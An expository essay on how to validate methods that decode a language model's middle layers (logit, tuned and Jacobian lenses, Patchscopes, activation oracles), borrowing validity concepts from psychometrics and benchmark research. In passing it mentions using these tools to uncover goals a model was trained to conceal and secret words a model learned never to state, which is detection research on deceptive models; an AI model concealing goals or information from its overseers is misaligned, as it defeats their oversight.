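# What Ground Truth Should Intermediate-Layer Decoding Methods Be Validated Against?

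## Reading a language model's middle layers

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it returns a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It computes these probabilities through dozens of processing stages, or layers, which pass along only long lists of numbers. Since 2020, researchers have built tools that turn those numbers into words. A *lens* maps the numbers at one layer to a ranked list, or a probability distribution, over the model's own vocabulary. A *verbaliser* is a second language model that receives the numbers and describes them in ordinary sentences. Researchers use both to look for things that never appear in the output, such as an unstated reasoning step or a goal that training has taught the model to conceal.

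When a lens returns "spider" halfway through a network, it may have picked up something the network was computing, or it may have produced a plausible word for some other reason. There is no record of what the middle layers compute to check it against, so researchers have often compared the lens's output with the model's final prediction, which they can observe. How well this tests a lens depends on how the model computes and on what the lens does to the model's internal states.

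### From tokens to a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words and pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which the first of these lenses was introduced, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix turns each input token into a vector, which is a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest version of GPT-2. Each layer then modifies that vector.

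In a transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what it finds. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the vector at layer $\ell$ for one token position, and $F_\ell$ is everything the layer adds. The running vector is called the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) unroll the recursion in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, showing that the state at any layer equals the original embedding plus the sum of all the updates so far.

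After the last layer $L$, the model rescales the vector (a step written $\mathrm{norm}$ below) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the *unembedding* $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L))$$

Training compares $p$ with the token that came next in the training text and adjusts the network to reduce the error. So the last layer has a target, and its state has an obvious interpretation because the model translates it into words. The earlier layers have no target of their own. What they compute has to help the final prediction, but training doesn't specify what layer 20 should contain or in what format.

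A prompt from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) shows the difficulty. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. A person would get there by thinking of *spider*, a word that occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. A step like this, computed on the way to the answer but not written down, is an *intermediate concept*. The expectation of finding *spider* in the middle layers comes from how people would solve the problem. A network could instead have learned a direct association between web-spinning and the number 8. It could also work in units for which there is no word. Barez and colleagues allow for this by defining a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description.

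### The logit lens

The simplest lens applies the unembedding too early. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took states from the middle of GPT-2 and treated them exactly as the model treats its last one:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The formula computes what the model would output if it stopped at a given layer. On GPT-2, these outputs often made sense. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, and the next layers gave shallow guesses with the right part of speech. By the middle of the network, the lens usually showed a fair guess at the next token, which later layers refined. For instance, after the fragment "an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before it showed the correct "oregressive".

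*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) expresses "stopping here" algebraically. The model's output is computed from $h_\ell$ plus all the updates that later layers add, and the logit lens sets those updates to zero.

The logit lens is not guaranteed to work. The original post gives two reasons why it might. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the vector mostly unchanged, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both tend to keep the layers in a common set of coordinates. But a network could rotate its vector at every layer, undo the rotations at the end, and compute exactly the same thing as GPT-2. The logit lens would return gibberish from its middle layers, even though all the information was intact. The logit lens therefore assumes, as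 *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states, that a concept in the middle of the network already lies along the direction it will have at the output.

So a state the lens can't read may still hold information. In one example from the same post, a text repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", and GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word becomes the lens's top token only in the very last layers. Earlier layers must have carried some usable information about it. The post presents the lens as a partial view, but on later models the lens had a worse problem. Belrose and colleagues found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, two openly released models, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

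### KL divergence and the tuned lens

To say how close a lens comes to the model's output, one needs a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. In research on lenses, $P$ is normally the model's final distribution and $Q$ is the lens's distribution. The result is zero when the two are equal, and it grows quickly when the lens assigns low probability to a token that has high probability under the model. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

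KL divergence changes when $P$ and $Q$ are swapped, so it is not a distance. Suppose the model gives two candidate tokens 50% each while a lens gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence of the lens from the model is then about 0.74 bits, and in the other direction about 0.53. nostalgebraist first misread the KL plots as a path on which the state jumps away from the input after one layer and then moves gradually towards the output, but withdrew that interpretation after a commenter pointed out that KL divergence does not measure distance along any path. The jump was far smaller when measured from the input side.

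*Final-output agreement* here means how closely a lens's distribution at a given layer matches the model's own next-token distribution. The standard measure is KL divergence, and the logit lens can score badly on it. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B over many texts and found that they were systematically biased towards some tokens, by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a very large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

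Their remedy was the *tuned lens*. It puts a learned correction, a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, between the hidden state and the unembedding:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$, which initially apply no correction ($A_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero). Training keeps the language model frozen and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. The matrix corrects for the drift of coordinates from layer to layer. The offset approximates the average contribution of the layers that the lens skips, which the logit lens treats as zero.

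The tuned lens needs no human labels, because it is trained to match the model's own output. Belrose and colleagues count this as an advantage over ordinary *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict a labelled property from a hidden state. A probe may learn to work out the property itself, while a lens fitted to the model's output isn't rewarded for learning more than the model has. That seems right, but the target also determines what counts as a good reading at every layer. If the model has so far only reached *spider* at some layer, a tuned lens that reads *8* there scores better than one that reads *spider*. Researchers using the tuned lens are therefore answering a slightly different question than with the logit lens, namely what the model will eventually output, as best one can predict from this state.

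The term "tuned lens" also covers more than one procedure. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) compares its method with a tuned lens fitted by least squares to match the last layer's vector rather than the output distribution. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia et al., 2026) keeps the KL target but restricts the correction to a low-rank change, which needs far fewer parameters, and fits 482 lenses to a single model with 70 billion parameters. The logit lens and the tuned lens are now early methods in the field, but researchers still fit lenses to the output.

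### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, also puts a matrix between the hidden state and the unembedding, but the matrix's entries are derivatives and are not fitted to the model's predictions.

Take the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ and nudge one of its numbers slightly. The nudge travels up through the remaining layers, and attention can carry it to later positions as well, so it shifts the final-layer state at position $t$ and at every position $t'$ after it. The table of all these sensitivities, each number of the late state against each number of the early one, is a Jacobian matrix. The J-lens averages such matrices over positions and over a body of ordinary text, by default a thousand sequences of 128 tokens. With $h_\ell(t)$ for the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $L$ for the last layer, the average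 and the lens built on it are:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{texts},\;t'\ge t}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the default version takes the derivatives at the second-to-last layer because including the final block sometimes made the readouts noisier. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ gives a direction in the residual stream for one vocabulary token. Experimenters can add these directions, called J-lens vectors, to a hidden state, remove them from it, or exchange one for another.

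The J-lens is meant to show what an intermediate state disposes the model to say, now or later. It covers later words by averaging over $t'$. It also averages over prompts, because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes a general readiness to produce a word with the particular way the model is using the concept in that context, and averaging is meant to isolate the readiness. The result can be far from the next token. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", *orange* ranked first in the J-lens over a range of layers. The next token, "edly", ranked first only in the final layers.

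The lens relies on approximations. It applies derivatives, which describe the effects of small changes, to the whole vector. It also averages them over typical text, so a reading shows what a similar state tends to promote across contexts, which may differ from what the state does in the current prompt. The lens has only one direction per token, so a concept like *photosynthesis* shows up as the fragment "phot", if at all. In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't tell whether those layers contain nothing a model could put into words or contain such content in a form that the averaged Jacobian doesn't capture.

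Published descriptions of the J-lens differ in how much they claim. Barez and colleagues write that it aims to show what the model is internally computing. Pettyjohn and colleagues more cautiously class all lenses as observational tools, which do not establish a causal mechanism by themselves. The formula fits the cautious description better. Unlike the tuned lens, whose objective Gurnee and colleagues call "correlational rather than causal", the J-lens uses a matrix that records the average causal effects of small changes. But applying that matrix to one state on one prompt only reads the state. Whether the model went on to use what the lens displayed has to be tested separately.

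### Patchscopes and trained verbalisers

A single token can convey only a little about a hidden state, so another group of methods uses a language model to describe the state in words. Patchscopes, from early 2024, copies a hidden state from one run of a model and pastes it into another run on a different prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used prompts such as a series of repetitions ("cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?"), with the copied state in place of the question mark, so that the model would continue by naming whatever the state encodes. Formally, one chooses a target prompt, a position and layer in it, a target model and a mapping $f$, and replaces the state found there with $f(h_\ell)$. The logit and tuned lenses are special cases in which the state goes straight to the last layer. Pasting the state into a new prompt prevents any further information from leaking in from the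 source prompt. However, the layers above the paste can still add information. If someone pastes a state for a country into "The capital of X is" and the right city comes out, the city may have come from those layers. Patchscopes claims only that the information "can be decoded" with the help of the later computation, and doesn't guarantee that the state itself stores all of it.

Trained verbalisers are models trained to answer questions about activations. In *LatentQA* by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), the target model reads a prompt containing a hidden instruction, such as to adopt a certain tone. GPT writes questions and answers about the instruction, and a copy of the target model learns to answer the questions from the activations alone. *Activation Oracles* by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) expanded the training to about a million examples, adding yes-or-no classification tasks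 and the prediction of the text before or after a given stretch of activations. The oracle scales an activation vector $v$ to the length of one of its own early states $h$ and adds it to that state: $h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\, v/\lVert v\rVert$. The user then asks the oracle a question in plain English. Such oracles have recovered secret words that a model had learned to hint at but never state. They are hard to evaluate because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains, an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text. The answer would then be correct but reveal nothing about how the model had interpreted the text.

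### Four claims a readout can support

Suppose a lens returns *spider* at a middle layer of the web-spinning prompt, or returns *8*. People draw quite different conclusions from readouts like these, often in the same paragraph and without marking the change. At least four need separating:

1. *Predictability*: the model's final answer can be predicted from this state.
2. *Presence*: the state carries this concept.
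3. *Use*: the model relies on the concept in producing this answer.
4. *Disposition*: the state inclines the model to say the word, here or at some later point.

Predictability is the easiest claim to check. One compares the lens's distribution with the model's output, using KL divergence or the share of matching top tokens. Close agreement shows that the intermediate state predicts the output, but what the lens decodes may not be a step in how the model computes it.

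Presence is probably the hardest of the four to establish. A decoder can find a concept in a state because the state encodes it, or because the decoder is powerful enough to work it out from other things the state encodes. Barez and colleagues make this distinction for probes, separating a property that is *encoded in* a representation from one that is merely *computable from* it. The distinction matters more for a verbaliser with billions of parameters than for a lens with a single matrix. Failure to find the concept is also weak evidence that it is absent, as the imaginary rotating network shows. A check on presence should therefore include cases where the content is known beforehand and controls in which a sound method should find nothing.

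Testing whether a model uses a decoded concept requires intervening on its hidden states. If the model relies on *spider*, replacing that component of the state with *ant* should change the answer from 8 to 6, and in Sonnet 4.5 it did. A model can use a concept for one task but not another, even when the passage is the same. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short texts in Spanish and other languages and set it several tasks. The language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often in every task. When they replaced *Spanish* with *French* in the hidden states, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage with the same swap, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it wasn't relying on the decoded word for that task.

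The J-lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the same model continued a text with a fixed line width, it broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have kept some count of characters. Yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens until the researchers asked for the count. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the information.

The J-lens is designed to measure disposition, which differs from predictability because the model may never say the word it is disposed to say. This can be tested by giving the model an occasion to say the word. Gurnee and colleagues added the J-lens vector for *lightning* to the model's states while it read a message, and told it that someone might have implanted a thought. The model did not use the word earlier in its reply, but did when it had to name the thought. A test confined to the next token would have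 missed this.

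## How psychologists validate a test with no correct answer to check against

An anxiety questionnaire is hard to validate for much the same reason as a lens that returns *spider*. Nobody can observe anxiety directly, so psychologists can't compare the scores with people's actual anxiety. They have only indirect signs, such as sweaty palms, a friend's impression or the score on an older questionnaire, and any of these may mislead. Psychologists call an unobservable quantity like anxiety a *construct*, and they have argued for about a century over what counts as evidence that a test measures one.

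### Criterion validity

Psychologists first validated tests by measuring how well they predicted an outside standard, called a *criterion*. According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, psychologists between 1900 and 1950 mostly understood validity as a statistical index of this relationship. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) still accept the index for some purposes. An employer may not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, but if a block test predicts something the employer does care about, the correlation is all the evidence the employer needs. Similarly, agreement with the model's final output is a good criterion for a researcher who only wants to know how early the model's answer becomes predictable.

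A criterion that only stands in for the construct can be flawed in two ways. It is *deficient* if it leaves out part of the construct, and *contaminated* if it also reflects something else. For example, if hunger means the body's need for food, time since the last meal is a deficient criterion because it leaves out how much energy the animal has spent.

The psychiatrist's judgement in Cronbach and Meehl's example probably has both faults. Suppose a psychologist suspects that patients who count the dots in a printed figure are compulsively rigid, and checks this against psychiatrists' ratings of rigidity. A psychiatrist rates one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The psychiatrist has seen only a small sample of the patient's behaviour, and the rating depends on what psychiatrists happen to notice. Cronbach and Meehl see no reason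 to think straightening blotters is a better sign of rigidity than counting dots. If several tests and the psychiatrist's ratings all correlate, they conclude that all of them reflect some common factor, so it would be arbitrary to call one of them the standard.

Contamination is especially harmful when people use the criterion to improve the test. If teachers' ratings of intelligence partly reflect children's good behaviour, a test author who keeps the questions that best match the ratings will keep some that measure good behaviour. The test's agreement with the ratings can then go up while the test gets worse. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it runs a similar risk when someone wants to read anything else from it.

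One could try to validate the criterion against a better one, but that one would need validating too. Cronbach and Meehl borrow the phrase "infinite frustration" for this regress.

Psychologists still see some use in a fallible criterion. Thermometers, for example, were first judged by how hot things felt. People noticed that a column of mercury expanded roughly in line with their sensations, and then found that different observers using it agreed closely. It gave nearly the same melting point each time for a given substance, and its readings rose almost linearly with the pressure of a gas. Eventually the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands with heat. By then, how hot things felt was only a minor piece of evidence that thermometers measure temperature.

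Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because it tended to agree with teachers' judgement. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would ask what had distorted the teachers' judgement. Cronbach and Meehl call this a "bootstraps" effect. It happened because other evidence replaced teachers' judgement as the reason to trust the test. Closer agreement with teachers could never have justified trusting the test over them, just as closer agreement with people's sense of heat could never have justified trusting a thermometer over the hand.

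### Construct validity and the network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl worked on these questions as members of an American Psychological Association committee that set standards for published tests. They treat "this test measures anxiety" as an ordinary scientific hypothesis. A theory of anxiety links it to observable things and to other constructs, and researchers can check whether test scores behave as the theory predicts. They call the whole system of links a *nomological network*. At least some of the links must involve observable things, because otherwise no result could count against the theory.

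Their example is an imaginary test, X, that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.) X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, because ambitious students would sweat as well.

Cronbach and Meehl then add more invented findings. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense someone is, .55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the person's thinking, and .68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. Patients with anxiety states have the highest average scores and people with psychopathic personalities the lowest. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which would be odd if it measured ambition. No single result is enough to show that X measures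 anxiety, but together they support that interpretation, provided that the theory of anxiety predicts the correlations that appeared and doesn't predict the ones that were absent.

A correlation can also be too high. Test designers choose questions for children's intelligence tests partly because older children do better on them, but Cronbach and Meehl would distrust a question whose results correlated .95 with age among elementary school pupils. Results on such a question would differ very little among children of the same age. A lens that matched the final output almost perfectly at every layer might raise a similar concern.

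Sometimes the correlations allow a rough estimate of how much of a test's variation comes from the construct. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. Suppose that creativity is, by definition, independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge and .60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity. Then:

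$$0.60^2 = 0.36 \;\le\; \text{share due to creativity} \;\le\; 1 - 0.40^2 = 0.84$$

The lower bound is uncertain because the test and the puzzle may also share something irrelevant. Cronbach and Meehl think researchers will rarely be able to do better than bounds like these, and they warn against looking for a single number to express how valid a test is.

Psychologists rate experiments above passive observation. If people score very differently when told to make a good impression on an employer than when told to tell the truth, the test is partly measuring how they want to appear. The psychologist Stanley Porteus found that patients who had had brain surgery did worse on his maze test but no worse on conventional verbal tests, and he argued that the maze therefore measured planfulness better.

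A failed prediction is harder to interpret than a successful one. The test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor test of either. The same three explanations are possible when a lens doesn't show *spider* on the web-spinning prompt. The lens may be insensitive, the model may compute 8 without representing *spider*, or the experimenter may have looked at the wrong token position. Cronbach and Meehl warn that a test developer who blames the theory every time is headed for "delusion". They allow researchers to keep the test and revise the theory, but they require fresh data for the revised version.

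### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959) observe in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a score always depends on both the trait and the method used to measure it. When people rate an acquaintance, a good overall impression raises all the ratings. On questionnaires, some people tend to agree with an item whatever it states. Two measures of unrelated traits can therefore correlate just because they use the same method, which is known as *shared method variance*.

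With only one trait or one method, researchers can't separate the trait's effect on scores from the method's. Campbell and Fiske therefore ask for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods, and a table of the correlations between all the resulting scores. The table can provide *convergent evidence*, that different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and *discriminant evidence*, that a measure doesn't track traits it isn't meant to measure. For lenses, the methods would be different decoders and the traits would be different kinds of content.

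One of their examples comes from a study by Burwen and Campbell, which used interviews and a checklist of descriptive traits to measure 57 people's attitudes towards their fathers, bosses and peers. The bold numbers below compare the same attitude across the two methods.

| | Father, interview | Boss, interview | Peers, interview | Father, checklist | Boss, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss, interview | .64 | | | | |
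| Peers, interview | .65 | .76 | | | |
| Father, checklist | **.40** | .08 | .09 | | |
| Boss, checklist | .19 | **−.10** | −.03 | .23 | |
| Peers, checklist | .27 | .11 | **.23** | .21 | .45 |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions. The first is that the bold values should be reliably above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Attitude to the father does reasonably well at .40. Attitude to the boss fails because the interview and checklist results don't agree at all.

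Each bold value should also be higher than the values in its row and column that involve a different attitude *and* a different method. The .40 for fathers is higher than all four of these values (.08, .09, .19 and .27), but the .23 for peers is lower than the .27 between the interview about fathers and the checklist about peers. Campbell and Fiske say that this condition may seem too obvious to need stating, but that published tests often fail it.

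The third condition, which is harder to meet, is that two methods' measurements of the same attitude should correlate more strongly than one method's measurements of different attitudes. In the interviews, attitudes to father and boss correlate .64, well above any of the bold values, so the results depended more on how the researchers asked than on whom they asked about.

Lastly, the attitudes should relate to one another in the same pattern within and across methods. Within each method, attitudes to the boss and to peers are the most closely related pair (.76 and .45). Across methods that relationship almost disappears (.11 and −.03), so much of it probably came from the methods. The checklist's reliabilities were also low, between .24 and .55, which would have lowered its correlations with everything. We can't tell from the matrix alone how much of the failure was due to this noise.

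If the researchers had only done interviews, they might have taken the .64 as evidence that people have a general attitude towards authority that covers both fathers and bosses. Campbell and Fiske found the same problem in much of the published data they examined. Schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated .74, but the courtesy ratings correlated only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In rats, hunger and thirst as measured by an activity wheel correlated .87. Each measure correlated about as strongly with itself on a second occasion, so both evidently reflected something about running in wheels.

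The George Washington Social Intelligence Test failed because its results gave little reason to regard social intelligence as separate from general mental ability. Three of its subtests correlated between .23 and .31 with one another, but one of them, on recognising people's mental states, correlated .47 with an ordinary vocabulary test.

The best personality ratings that Campbell and Fiske could find covered 124 clinical psychology students on 22 traits. The students rated themselves, and their teammates and the assessment staff also rated them. Only 13 of the traits passed a strict statistical test in all three comparisons between raters. That count is somewhat inflated because the staff had seen the other ratings before making their own.

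Convergent evidence is easier to get than discriminant evidence. Campbell and Fiske accept agreement between two clearly different methods as a minimum for convergence. Discriminant evidence is always incomplete, because a researcher can only show that a measure of one trait differs from measures of the other traits in the table. Social poise, for example, may be easy to distinguish from an interest in art but much harder to distinguish from leadership.

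### Messick's two threats

Textbooks came to divide validity into types, mainly content, criterion and construct validity. Messick's 1995 article, *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, unites them under one question, whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of the scores. Every kind of evidence is relevant to that question, including the social consequences of testing. Harm to a group counts against a test's validity if it happens because the test measures the wrong thing, whereas harmful use of accurate scores is a problem of social policy.

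Messick describes two ways a test can go wrong, and a test can have both. In *construct under-representation*, the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, the scores also respond to other things. These are essentially the same faults as deficiency and contamination in a criterion, but they occur in the test itself. Irrelevant influences can make a test too hard, as when poor readers fail a science exam because its prose is difficult, or too easy, as when some candidates already know the passage in a reading test.

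The lenses have both problems. The Jacobian lens under-represents concepts that have no single-token name. The logit lens's systematic bias toward certain tokens adds variance unrelated to the state it is reading.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick admits this is often contentious. Skill at explaining mathematics might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but the American teachers' council he cites includes it in a broader ability called "mathematical power". Likewise, an early reading of *8* on the web-spinning prompt may be irrelevant variance or the right result, depending on what the lens is for.

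Messick also thinks that changes in scores under experimental treatment are probably more informative than patterns of correlation, and that direct studies of the processes that produce the responses are possibly the most informative. Psychologists can do such studies by asking people to think aloud as they answer.

### The causal account of validity

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) say validity theory had become much too complicated. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Agreement with other tests is not part of their definition.

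The case for this is strong when a test's correlation with an attribute is a poor guide to whether the test measures it. Height and weight correlate at about .80, but a bathroom scale doesn't measure height. Correlations also depend on the sample. If a carpenter measures a hundred rods of exactly the same length, the readings can't correlate with length because length doesn't vary, even if the tape measure is accurate.

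Defining a construct by its network also seldom singles out one attribute, because most psychological theories aren't detailed enough. If intelligence were just whatever rises with general knowledge and falls with criminal behaviour, many different attributes would qualify. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to study how the attribute affects the scores instead of concentrating on how it relates to other attributes.

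One reply is that validity is a property of the conclusions drawn from a test's scores, not of the test itself, since the same score may support one conclusion and not another. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", and Messick likewise applies validity to the meaning of scores. The validity theorist Michael Kane raises a different objection, that causal claims are hard to establish. Joel Michell, who works on the theory of measurement, has criticised the older formula that a valid test measures what it is supposed to measure, because he thinks it presupposes that the attribute can be measured.

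Kane's point doesn't seem to defeat the definition, because a condition can be the right one even if it's hard to check. His point does explain why psychologists keep collecting convergent and discriminant evidence, which is often the best they can get. The first reply matters more for lenses, because the same readout can support a claim about what the model is disposed to say without supporting one about what it used.

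The hidden state always causes a lens's reading, since the lens has no other input. But we don't know which feature of the state was responsible. On the causal account, a reading of *spider* is valid if the state carries that concept and the lens returned the word because of it. Swapping *spider* for *ant* mainly tests a separate causal question, which is whether the concept then affects the model's answer.

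The two camps define validity differently but look for similar evidence in practice. Messick most favours direct study of the process behind a response, and Borsboom and colleagues ask for much the same thing.

### Construct validity in AI benchmarks

Psychologists don't always follow their own advice. Borsboom (2006) complains that mainstream psychological testing hardly uses formal measurement models. AI researchers have recently begun to apply the same ideas to benchmarks, the standard question sets they use to compare models. A benchmark score is easy to obtain, but it is meant to measure a construct such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", which can't be observed directly.

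*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmarks from the leading machine learning and language processing conferences through 2024. From 46,114 articles, the team selected 445, which 29 specialists read and coded. About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity, even under a loose standard that counted authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better. About a third compared the new benchmark with others for similar abilities, the minimum needed for convergent evidence.

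The reviewers' judgements were imperfect measurements. For the 46 papers that two reviewers coded, their agreement corrected for chance was .524, where 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the overall picture would hold despite a fair amount of disagreement.

Several of the problems in the review fit Messick's categories. Around a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, which can itself be difficult for a model, so a low score may reflect trouble with the format. A model that has seen the test questions in training may instead score high by answering from memory.

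Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to separate abilities from scores statistically. Psychologists have long done this with *latent factor models*, which explain many observed scores by a few unobserved quantities. In the simplest version,

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j c_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is model $i$'s score on benchmark $j$, $c_i$ is the model's ability, $\lambda_j$ states how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is error. Researchers estimate $\lambda$ and $c$ from the correlations between benchmarks.

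When researchers fit factor models to language models' scores, the dominant factor tends to be a proxy for model size. Larger models do better at almost everything, so benchmarks correlate whether or not they measure the same ability. In Kearns's alternative model, ability depends on size, and scores depend on ability, with some error. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, this adds a missing law to the network. Kearns's model fitted a large set of public leaderboard results better than the ordinary factor models did. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than methods based purely on scaling laws, which relate performance to model size.

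The size problem shows how measures can converge without being valid. Kearns suggests in his introduction that even flawed benchmarks should yield better estimates when there are many of them, by the law of large numbers. Averaging removes errors that differ from one benchmark to the next, but not an influence that pushes all the scores in the same direction. Ten lenses that all favour common words would likewise agree with one another because of that shared bias.

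### How far the comparison holds for model internals

Psychological testing and intermediate-layer decoding face much the same basic difficulty. In both, a plausible reading is easy to get, and several instruments may agree because of how they work rather than because their readings are correct.

Researchers who study models have far better experimental access than psychologists do. Someone who takes an anxiety test twice remembers the first occasion, and may have had a bad week in between. A model researcher can copy a hidden state exactly, apply any number of lenses to it, and change one component and rerun the rest of the model with everything else held fixed. Much of classical validity theory relies on correlations because psychologists could seldom intervene on the construct itself. Porteus had to make do with surgical patients, but lens researchers can intervene directly, so they have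 less excuse for using correlations alone.

Lenses are also harder to validate because researchers usually want to know what a particular state contained on a particular prompt, while most psychometric evidence concerns differences between people and doesn't automatically apply to any one of them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a model of such differences doesn't support causal conclusions about an individual unless it also represents processes within that person. Similarly, a lens that is right on average over ten thousand prompts could still be wrong about the one being studied. The researcher can at least go back and experiment on that prompt.

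It is also unclear what in a model would correspond to the trait. Psychologists treat proneness to anxiety as lasting and as varying in degree from person to person. The concept *spider* may be present for only a few layers at one token position, and another model may encode it quite differently or not at all. Good results for a lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 are therefore a reason to try it on the next model, but it has to be validated there almost from scratch.

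There is also little theory about *spider* as a construct beyond the analogy with human reasoning, whereas Cronbach and Meehl could draw on decades of work about how anxious people behave. This affects what one can conclude when two methods disagree. Campbell and Fiske list three explanations: neither method works, one of them doesn't, or the trait "is not a functional unity" and the methods respond to different things. The third possibility might lead a psychologist studying anxiety to split the concept in two. For a hidden state, it might mean that nothing in the model corresponds to the word *spider*, and that the two lenses each detect something real for which there is no word.

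## What agreement with the final output measures

Researchers train lenses to reduce their KL divergence from the final output, and they also rank lenses by it. This works for someone who only wants to predict the model's answer, but it is much less clear how useful a low KL divergence is to someone looking for an intermediate concept such as *spider*.

### How researchers compute the scores

To score a lens, researchers run the model on a large sample of text and apply the lens at every layer and token position. They compute the KL divergence between each reading and the model's final output distribution at that position, then average over all positions to get one number per layer.

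*Top-1 agreement* is the share of positions at which the lens and the model rank the same token first. Some studies instead count the overlap between longer lists, such as the top five tokens in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), which applies lenses to protein models, reports both overlap and KL divergence, because the two can disagree. Suppose the model gives three tokens 50%, 30% and 20%, and the lens gives them 90%, 5% and 5%. The top token is the same, but the divergence is about 0.75 bits. If the model instead gives two tokens 51% and 49%, and the lens gives them 49% and 51%, the top token differs but the divergence is only about 0.001 bits.

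*Perplexity* uses the text itself as the criterion. If $q_i$ is the probability that the lens gave to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ positions

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q_i\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to an even guess among 20 tokens. In practice, measuring a lens's perplexity is close to the same test as measuring KL divergence. If the model's probabilities matched how often each token actually comes next, the lens's perplexity would equal the model's own perplexity times $2^D$, where $D$ is the average divergence in bits, so each extra bit would double the lens's perplexity.

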